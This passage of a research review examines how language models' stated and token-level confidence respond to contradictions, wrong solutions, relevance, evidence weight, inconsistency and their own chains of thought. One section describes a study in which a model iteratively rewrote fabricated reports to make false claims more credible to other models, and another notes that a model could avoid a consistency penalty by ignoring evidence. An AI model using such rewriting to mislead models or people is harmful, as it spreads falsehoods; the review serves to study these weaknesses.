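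Kim and colleagues also made passages less coherent while keeping their evidence, by adding sentences that contradicted about half of the original text. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on SciQ was 0.945 with the contradictions and 0.943 without them, and its accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-4o's confidence was 0.977 with the contradictions and 0.986 without them. If confidence depended on coherence, it should have dropped noticeably. They suggest that the models picked out the sentences that agreed with what they had learned in training. That would work for school science but not for a claim about an unfamiliar person or event.

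Another of their tests compared detailed passages with general ones, both containing the right answer to the SciQ question. With the detailed passages, both models stated higher confidence but gave fewer correct answers. Token-level confidence didn't show a similar rise.

This result is one of the more direct signs that detail can raise stated confidence without improving the answer. The extra facts may have made the right answer harder to find while making the text look more authoritative. But the detailed and general passages were separate texts written by a language model, so they could have differed in other ways, such as length or how plainly they stated the answer. The test also didn't vary whether the details fitted together, so it concerns specificity more than coherence.

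### Wrong solutions to mathematics problems

The largest rise in unjustified confidence came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Kim and colleagues made a wrong version of each solution by replacing its statements with conflicting ones. They also made solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. The table gives average stated confidence, with accuracy in parentheses.

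| Text supplied with the problem | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 (7.8%) | 0.92 (24.0%) |
| Correct solution | 1.00 (95.1%) | 0.99 (97.0%) |
| Wrong solution | 0.93 (2.3%) | 0.88 (16.5%) |
| Faulty steps, right answer | 0.99 (84.3%) | 0.83 (54.0%) |
| Solution to another problem | 0.77 (6.6%) | 0.89 (19.5%) |

When the prompt included a wrong solution, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 93% and got 2.3% of the problems right. Its token-level confidence also rose, from 0.22 to 0.74. A solution to a different problem barely changed its stated confidence. The steps had to be about the same problem to raise it much, just as the judges of pictures became more accepting only when the explanation was about the right picture.

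GPT-4o's stated confidence, however, fell slightly when it was given a wrong solution. It fell further, from 0.92 to 0.83, when the model was given faulty steps that led to the right answer, even though its accuracy more than doubled. GPT-4o apparently detected the faults in the steps, and a model that can check an argument has less need to rely on how convincing it looks. GPT-3.5 was almost as confident with faulty steps as with correct ones.

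GPT-3.5's behavior on GSM8K was also unusual, since conflicting passages lowered both models' average stated confidence on the science and trivia questions. Across all the models and datasets, the effect of such passages on confidence wasn't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 could solve very few of the mathematics problems unaided, probably because the prompt left no room for working, so it had little to rely on except the supplied solutions. Trusting a supplied solution is sensible when most are right, but it fails badly when an experimenter fills the prompt with wrong ones.

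### The dilution effect

People also become less confident when they read irrelevant facts. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people make less extreme predictions about someone when useless facts accompany a useful one. They called this the dilution effect. The earlier witness's report raised the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.31. Learning that the suspect has two sisters and prefers tea to coffee should leave it at 0.31, but someone subject to dilution might lower it to 0.2.

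Resemblance to a stereotype can explain both this effect and the Linda problem, where an added detail made a statement seem more probable. A detail that fits the stereotype makes a person resemble it more, while an irrelevant detail makes them resemble it less. If language models' confidence also follows resemblance, it should rise with fitting details and fall with irrelevant ones.

The results so far are compatible with this. Supporting explanations made most judges accept more answers, and mismatched ones made all 14 accept fewer. But neither Cai and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested dilution, because their irrelevant text replaced the evidence instead of accompanying it. A mismatched explanation is also some evidence against the answer, since someone who gives a nonsensical reason may not know the subject.

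A proper test would give a model the witness's report, first alone and then with a few useless facts added, and compare the two probabilities. It should also include evidence against a claim, to distinguish dilution from general doubt. Suppose a report lowers the probability of another claim from 0.5 to 0.2. If useless facts dilute the evidence, adding them should move the model's estimate back up toward 0.5. A model that simply becomes more doubtful when the prompt is cluttered would lower its estimate whether the evidence was for or against the claim.

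### Fabricated news reports

People who want a model to believe a falsehood will write text that supports it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. The hard claims subtly distorted the articles. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone signals across Latin America for several hours.

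GPT-4.1 then wrote three pieces of support for each claim. The first drafts were social media comments that implied the claim was true. For the eclipse, one began, "Wow, I didn't realize eclipses could affect our phones and internet!" In response to two further prompts, GPT-4.1 assessed how authentic the text was and then rewrote it to be more credible. After one round, the comment had become a report that experts on a major television network had warned of disruption. After three rounds, the network was Televisión Nacional de Chile and the experts were local astronomers.

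Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table shows GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims, and some features of the supporting text at all three difficulty levels.

| Supporting text | Average words per piece | Gives a date or time | Names a major news outlet | GPT-5's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.94 |
| First draft | 23 | 4% | 1% | 1.72 |
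| After one rewrite | 42 | 35% | 17% | 3.57 |
| After three rewrites | 51 | 44% | 27% | 3.91 |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical. For the other models, the comments shifted the average by at most about 0.2 in either direction. Empty support therefore had little effect here too, and the big increase came only with the first rewrite.

That rewrite made the pieces nearly twice as long, added dates and sources, and removed statements that conflicted with well-known facts. Most importantly, it turned a reaction into testimony. A report that experts have warned that eclipses affect phones is evidence that they do, if the report is genuine, but someone's surprise at hearing the claim is not. We can therefore learn very little about coherence from the jump from 1.72 to 3.57, because the apparent evidence became much stronger at the same time.

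The later rewrites made smaller changes, and belief rose more slowly, reaching 3.97 after five rounds. Even these rewrites added words, dates and sources. A test that isolates coherence could use three reports that name the same kinds of source and vary only whether their accounts fit together. The results give some reason to doubt that the fit would matter much, since a single report that had been rewritten three times raised GPT-5's average belief by 85% with no other reports to agree with it, and further reports added less.

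The increase from distrust to a score near 4 could be reasonable for a reader who takes the reports at face value. Suppose, for example, that a model gives a hard claim a probability of 0.2, and that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then justifies a probability of 0.5. Three independent reports would justify 0.94, but if all three come from the same author, the probability should stay at 0.5. These numbers are invented, and a score on a five-point scale isn't a probability.

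The models had several reasons to do so. The prompt asked whether they believed the claim "based on the provided evidence", and they couldn't look anything up. Two human misinformation experts, also working without search, rated a sample of 200 reports 3.79 out of 5 for credibility on average. The main objection is that the reports came without links or any other sign of their source. Since anyone can have a language model write such a report, a cautious reader should give it a much lower likelihood ratio than a real broadcast.

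After three rewrites, GPT-5's belief in the hard claims also varied by topic, averaging 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sports. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be more careful about health. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo ended up at 4.05 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it didn't, although its scores without supporting text were almost the same in both modes. Wan and colleagues think that reasoning models favor coherence within the prompt over facts they already know. They didn't test this explanation, and when Qwen-turbo reasoned, it may simply have given more weight to the instruction to use the evidence.

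Adding the fabricated reports to the prompt also changed GPT-5's suggestion in 29% of 800 requests for advice. The rate would be lower in general, because all 800 requests came from cases where the reports had already led GPT-5 to misjudge the claim.

All the claims in the study were false, so the scores can't distinguish a model that has become more trusting of everything from one that has become worse at spotting falsehoods. As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose having a model write a short analysis of each report's purpose and placing it before the report. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. The analysis might lower belief in true claims just as much, but the study didn't test any. Cai and colleagues did include right answers, which revealed a general change in leniency.

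### Relevance and style

A model can also trust a passage more because it is obviously about the question. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected passages from real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and recorded which passage its answer followed. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer followed it.

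They then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references, more information or a more confident tone made little difference or lowered it. The win rate rose when they added a sentence at the start stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself. This sentence contains no evidence on aspartame and would fit in front of either passage. The models were all from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, and the study measured which answer they chose, not how confident they were.

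This seems to conflict with the results for fabricated reports, where dates and named sources were associated with much higher belief. But the web passages already contained arguments and facts, so one more reference added little, while the social media comments initially had neither. The tasks also differ, and a style that affects how much a model believes a single report may not determine which of two conflicting passages it follows.

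Wan, Wallace and Klein also asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how convincing a single passage was. These ratings had little connection with the passages' win rates. So a model's rating of evidence can be a poor guide to how that evidence affects its answers.

Relevance helps to explain several of the earlier results. The supporting explanations were about the picture, unlike the empty ones. GPT-3.5 became more confident after seeing a wrong solution to the problem it was asked about, but its confidence hardly changed after a solution to a different problem. In all these cases, though, the relevant text also asserted or implied an answer, so a model could have been responding to the text's relevance or to that answer.

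The best-known evidence that coherence matters comes from a 2023 study by Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues, who tested what models do when a passage contradicts something they learned in training. Earlier researchers had made false passages by swapping one name for another, and models often ignored those passages. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write entire false passages, and the models they tested accepted these coherent passages much more readily.

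However, swapping a name also leaves behind evidence against the false answer. If someone replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an article about Australia's capital, the article may still mention Lake Burley Griffin, which is in Canberra. A model that has learned where the lake is then has a good reason to distrust the article. A passage written from scratch has no such leftover details, so the model has less reason to reject it. Some of the extra trust in the coherent passages was therefore justified, and measuring the rest would require false passages that differ in coherence but contain equally little evidence against the false answer.

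## Whether confidence follows the amount of evidence

A model that ignores text that contains no evidence can still misjudge real evidence. One can test for this by adding real evidence in known amounts and measuring how far the model's estimates move.

### Strength and weight

Three heads in four tosses and 30 heads in 40 are both 75% heads, but the longer run is much better evidence about the coin. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 60% one by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior odds are therefore 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

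| Result | Share of heads | Heads minus tails | Posterior odds | Probability of the 60% coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 4 | 75% | 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 30 heads in 40 | 75% | 20 | about 3,300 | 0.9997 |
| 4 heads in 4 | 100% | 4 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| 22 heads in 40 | 55% | 4 | 5.1 | 0.84 |

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2002, first published in 1992), Griffin and Tversky call the share of heads the strength of the evidence and the number of tosses its weight. The last two rows of the table justify the same confidence, though four heads out of four look far more convincing than 22 out of 40. In the experiments that Tversky (1990) summarizes in *Decision Under Conflict*, people were overconfident when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and underconfident when the sample was large and the proportion moderate.

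The same thing happens with impressions of people. In one of these experiments, students who didn't know each other talked for five minutes and then predicted their own and their partner's choices in a game where players could cooperate or betray each other. On average they were 84% confident about their own choices and right 81% of the time, but 83% confident about their partner's and right only 68% of the time. The short conversation had given them a strong impression based on little evidence. A good story could do the same to a reader, because it can strongly suggest one conclusion while containing only one or two relevant facts.

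### What 64 coin tosses are worth

A probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) probability of heads. That is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. The difference in evidence shows only when the estimates are updated. One more head raises the first to 0.60 and the second to 0.51.

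In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this fact to measure weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They told a model about some past tosses and asked for an estimate, then added new tosses, usually sixteen, and asked again. They gave the past tosses either as a record of every result or as a summary with only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence, so the new tosses should move both estimates equally.

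Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in the old and new tosses and fitted the equation

estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads).

Here a measures how much the old tosses still count, S measures how much the new ones count, and c is a constant. With sixteen new tosses, the old evidence is worth

w = 16 × a ÷ S

tosses. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, a is 64 ÷ 82 and S is 16 ÷ 82, so w is 64. If a and S were both 0.4, the model would be treating its 64 old tosses as if they were 16.

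Li and colleagues controlled for the starting estimate in six of the models. They picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B they moved it about the same distance in both cases.

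The table shows how many tosses 64 tosses effectively counted as in five of the nine models. Every entry should be 64. Some questions asked for the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and others for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
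| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In the three smallest, the weight of a summary also depended little on how much evidence it contained. When the stated number of tosses rose from 8 to 64, the weight should have grown by a factor of 8, but in these models it grew by a factor of at most 3.5 and sometimes fell. In Qwen3.8-27B, it grew too much, by a factor of 15.

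The models also moved their estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave sixteen new tosses as a count as when it listed each result. In Qwen3-32B, S was between 0.45 and 0.51 for a count and between 0.22 and 0.27 for a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was between 0.80 and 0.89 for a count and between 0.23 and 0.47 for a list. The correct value is 0.20 after 64 earlier tosses and 0.62 after 8, the shortest record in the study, so Qwen3.8-27B overreacted to the count in every case.

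These results count against the idea that more text means more confidence. The list of sixteen results is longer than the count and contains the same evidence, yet it had about half the effect. When Li and colleagues added the sixteen results to the end of a 64-toss record instead of starting a new line, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to heads as the next token didn't change. Models seem to use a sentence that states the totals more easily than sixteen more letters at the end of a long line. But these are estimates of a coin's bias, and a longer story could still raise a model's confidence that a claim is true.

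Stated estimates and token probabilities also responded to different information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully. The model's stated number of heads in the next 100 tosses followed the record with a slope of only 0.02. When a source told the model the probability of heads, the stated number changed a lot but the token probability hardly changed.

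Models that could reason before answering did much better. Three of the open models wrote down the counts first, and then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the corresponding record. So the large errors in the table may mostly affect models that answer immediately.

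### Single sentences with a known direction

Everyday evidence rarely comes as a count. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used descriptions of everyday scenes from an existing dataset. For each scene, people had written one sentence that makes a statement about the scene more likely to be true and another that makes the statement less likely. In an invented example, a woman is running along a railway platform, and the statement is that she is late for a train. "She keeps checking her watch" should raise the statement's probability, and "She is wearing a race number" should lower it. The models estimated the probability with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations.

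In all 15 combinations of models and settings, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Individual estimates were less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol's moved the right way 83% of the time, moved the wrong way 9% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. Those of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, moved the right way 55% of the time and the wrong way 16% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may come from the dataset's labels. Jhang checked 20 other sentences by hand and disagreed with three of the labels.

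Jhang also tested the same sentences as hearsay, by putting "Someone said that" in front of them. A report that something is true is weaker evidence than knowing it is true. Suppose that a statement has a probability of 0.75 if some fact holds and 0.45 if it doesn't, and that the fact has a probability of 1/6. The statement's probability is then 0.50, and learning the fact raises it to 0.75. If someone's report raises the probability of the fact only to 0.8, the statement's probability should be

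0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.69.

Hearsay should therefore move this estimate by 19 points instead of 25. In 13 of the 15 setups, hearsay moved estimates less, by between 2.0 and 8.9 points. But it also increased the share of estimates that moved the wrong way, from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo 2. A discount for unreliability, as in the calculation above, makes a rise smaller but can't turn it into a fall. Perhaps the models sometimes took "someone said" as a hint that the report was false.

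The dataset gives only the direction of each change, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved too far or not far enough. GPT-6.1 Sol's confidence rose by an average of 26 points after supporting sentences, which could be too large or too small a change.

### Comparing updates with outcomes

Researchers can more easily judge how much a model should update when they know how each case turned out. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 test cases from published biological data. In a typical case, the hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly,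 whose result the model doesn't see.

Igoe and colleagues gave models some of the cases again with more and more of the results, to see how far each new result moved the estimate. Suppose a result moves a model from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 4. If updates like this are the right size, the odds that these hypotheses are true should be four times the odds for hypotheses that stayed near 20% after a new result. The comparison is summarized in a number called β. A β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a β below 1 means the model overreacts. If β were 0.5, the result should only have doubled the odds, taking the model from 20% to 33%.

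On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. But the updates were generally too large. In one of the biological fields, most models also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on a single gene, and too little to results for other drugs that work in the same way.

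GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their average squared error was no better than always answering 50% would give, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Part of this comes from the test itself, because half the hypotheses are true by design and the models had no access to that proportion. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

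### Checking estimates against one another

Known outcomes are scarce, so researchers often check whether a model's estimates agree with one another. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0,

because "A or B" is true either when A is true or when B is true without A. Suppose a model is asked about the weather on a random day in England and answers 0.42 for "cold", 0.26 for "rainy and not cold", and 0.58 for "cold or rainy". The sum is 0.10, so no single set of probabilities can produce all three answers.

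In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths used eight such sums to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on weather and politics. The errors followed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms averaged close to zero, and each additional plus term pushed the average further above zero. The larger model in each family made smaller errors. The noise that Costello and Watts proposed could explain the pattern, since it pulls estimates toward 50%. If a model misreads each case with probability 0.1, true probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60 give exactly the answers above. The 0.1 that noise adds to each estimate cancels out only when the sum has as many plus terms as minus terms.

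The law of total probability provides a harder test, because the model has to infer something the prompt doesn't state. It is the rule behind the earlier example of a careful or careless news source. In one of Potash's items, three such sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt includes their track records. The evidence gives a probability of 0.258 that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

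0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for all of these probabilities in separate conversations, then compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the gap between the two in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns show how far the direct answers were from the truth when the gap was small and when it was large.

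| Model | Average gap | Error when the gap was at most 0.1 | Error when the gap was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The average gap varied about 4.5-fold, and every model was less accurate where its answers were less consistent. Part of this link is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The large-gap figures rest on only two cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Opus. The gap is still a useful warning sign, because anyone can compute it without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the answer implied by the model's other estimates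 was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

The largest gaps came from claims that combined several linked statements and gave the evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers. These claims are the closest in the study to a story. If linked statements became more believable simply because they fit together, the models' direct answers should have been higher than their other estimates implied. Haiku's were higher on average for these claims, and Gemini's were lower, so the results don't support a general bias of this kind.

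Someone could also profit by betting against inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain and 0.8167 to either one, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At those odds, a gambler can bet on each of the two separately and against the combined range, and make a profit whatever the stock does. This set of bets is called a Dutch book.

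Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This measure varied about a hundredfold between models, while the models' squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

They then added short notes from the user to the prompts of one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the notes made its answers significantly less consistent, even obviously irrelevant ones such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The biggest increases in inconsistency came from a note expressing optimism and one giving the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and the guaranteed profit could grow tenfold. A real news headline about the company also made the answers less consistent. Since both relevant and irrelevant text had this effect, a change in consistency can't be used to tell whether the added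 text was evidence.

### Consistent estimates that ignore evidence

A model can be perfectly consistent and still learn nothing from evidence. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because all the probabilities fit a single possible outcome.

Potash's test has the same limitation. Suppose a model answers 0.30 when asked whether the textile plant will close, 0.30 again if the Gazette is careful, and 0.30 if it is careless. Then

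0.258 × 0.30 + 0.742 × 0.30 = 0.30,

so the gap is zero. The model has treated the Gazette's reliability as irrelevant, and only a comparison with the correct values of 0.114 and 0.374 reveals the mistake. Potash makes that comparison separately.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report a similar result in practice in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 questions that take two steps, such as who directed the film that won a certain prize. They also asked only the second step, with the answer to the first supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the shorter one, so confidence in the shorter one should be at least as high. It was lower in 31% of cases when they measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, and in 4.9% when they used the model's stated confidence.

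Stated confidence looks better here only because it was almost always close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.559, barely above chance, compared with 0.825 for sampling agreement. A model that always states 100% confidence passes this test because multiplying its confidence in each step (1 × 1) gives its confidence in the full question (1). The 31% figure is also imperfect because it relies on 16 sampled answers per question, so chance alone would sometimes make agreement lower on the shorter question.

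CoherenceBench, the set of tests by Matta and colleagues, also checks whether a model's confidence in all its different answers to a question adds up to 100%. Stated confidence missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average, because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers. A measure of confidence can therefore do well on one consistency test and still be useless.

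Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can also be consistent by accepting neither a statement nor its negation. They therefore also score how much the model commits to by adding the probabilities it assigns to the two.

These gaps matter for training. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with a penalty for answers that allow a Dutch book. This improved consistency more than training on squared error did, even on types of question the model wasn't trained on. But a model could avoid the penalty by giving the same consistent answers whatever evidence it reads. Detecting this requires comparing the model's estimates before and after new evidence, with some independent knowledge of how much they should change.

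## How a model's own reasoning changes its confidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they wrote most of the text that affects their confidence. This reasoning should count as evidence for an answer only if it would have been different had the answer been wrong, but it can raise confidence simply by leading up to an answer.

### How reasoning settles the answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and tells the model to think step by step. The model's first few words favour Sydney, the best-known city. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the model continues with facts that make Sydney seem like the capital, such as its size and historical importance. When the reasoning reaches "so the capital is", the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, though it might have given it 0.15 without any reasoning.

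The 0.99 may be a perfectly good estimate of which word comes next in this particular text. But the model could have written a different chain of thought. To find the probability that it ends up with a given answer, one has to average over every chain of thought r that it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r).

Suppose 60% of the model's possible chains of thought lead to Canberra and 40% to Sydney, and after each chain the model gives that chain's city a probability of 0.99 and the other city 0.01. The model then answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Yet nearly every answer has a token-level confidence of 0.99, whichever city it names. Sampling agreement avoids this problem because the model generates a new chain for each sampled answer, so about six answers in ten will be "Canberra".

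### Evidence from questions about pictures

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about pictures, with and without reasoning. They recorded the token-level confidence of each answer, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a version of P(True) in which the model answers "yes" or "no".

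The researchers tested how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking how quickly the error rate fell. A score of 1 means the measure ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a random order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The last row is for a version of the model that its developers trained to reason at length.

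| Reasoning | Accuracy | Token-level confidence | P(True) | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Prompted | 70% | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Trained | 80% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but its token-level confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right, and was almost useless in the trained version. Agreement among sampled answers became a much better guide, though it isn't always reliable. All three measures got worse on a test of recognizing cat and dog breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy.

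Token-level confidence rose by about the same amount on average for right and wrong answers. It still became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because the size of the rise varied between answers for reasons that had little to do with whether they were right. Some of this variation probably came from how often the chain of thought mentioned the answer. Answers with more mentions tended to have higher token-level confidence, even among wrong answers, but the number of mentions was almost unrelated to P(True) or sampling agreement.

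This correlation could also arise because a model that is already sure of an answer mentions it more often. To test this, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions about pictures, the ranking score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the mentions raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

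On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Mathematical reasoning can determine the answer without stating it. For example, "half of 48 is" leaves little doubt about what comes next. Masking random tokens made the ranking even worse, probably because it removed numbers needed for the calculation.

In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered each of 200 MathVista questions several times. After each answer, the prompt asked it to reason further and answer again, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the context. After one round, the probability the model gave its answer rose to almost 1 and stayed there. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating itself rather than becoming more accurate. This is an extreme case, since the model could copy its previous answer, but it shows that token-level confidence may mean little once an answer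 is in the context.

### Larger increases on wrong answers

Text-only models show a similar effect. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 exam questions on 57 subjects. They prompted the models either to give only the letter of the answer or to reason in at least three steps first. All seven models gave the chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

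This difference is partly to be expected because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If right answers average a probability of 0.90 without reasoning, they can gain at most 0.10, while wrong answers that start at 0.60 can gain up to 0.40. The wrong answers with and without reasoning also come from partly different questions, because reasoning corrects some errors and introduces others.

A better comparison uses only the questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is unchanged, so any change in calibration must come from confidence. With reasoning, the expected calibration error on these questions rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, it rose for five models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, presumably because reasoning improved their accuracy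 enough to offset their higher confidence.

Confidence can rise even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A model's reasoning called all four symptoms, leaving no option to choose, yet the model chose the right one with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another case, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that token-level confidence after reasoning doesn't simply measure how coherent the reasoning is.

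### Reasoning that improves stated confidence

Stated confidence often improves with reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, with ordinary versions built on the same four base models. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination they used. In the other three, the ordinary model did better only on how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

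On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B was better calibrated than the ordinary model, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.129. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the reasoning version was right 72.7% of the time and the ordinary model 71.8%. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two bands centered on 85% and 95% confidence. The reasoning version used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%.

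Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as their reasoning went on, while the ordinary models' calibration showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. On one question about ancient Athens, a reasoning model gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when its reasoning mentioned that he had created the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

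Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning mattered by editing chains of thought from the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B and giving them back to the model. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
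| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the model's reasoning left a straight argument for the final answer. Accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error almost quadrupled, to about the level with no reasoning. This is one of the clearest signs that a one-sided account can distort a model's stated confidence.

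Cutting the second thoughts from the model's reasoning isn't a clean test of narrative coherence, because the edit also removed evidence about whether the answer was right. A model probably has more second thoughts when its answer is wrong, so even a careful reader would trust the edited version too much. The edited version was also shorter than the original.

Ordinary models can also benefit from exploratory reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's calibration error on trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

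### Longer reasoning about experts' confidence

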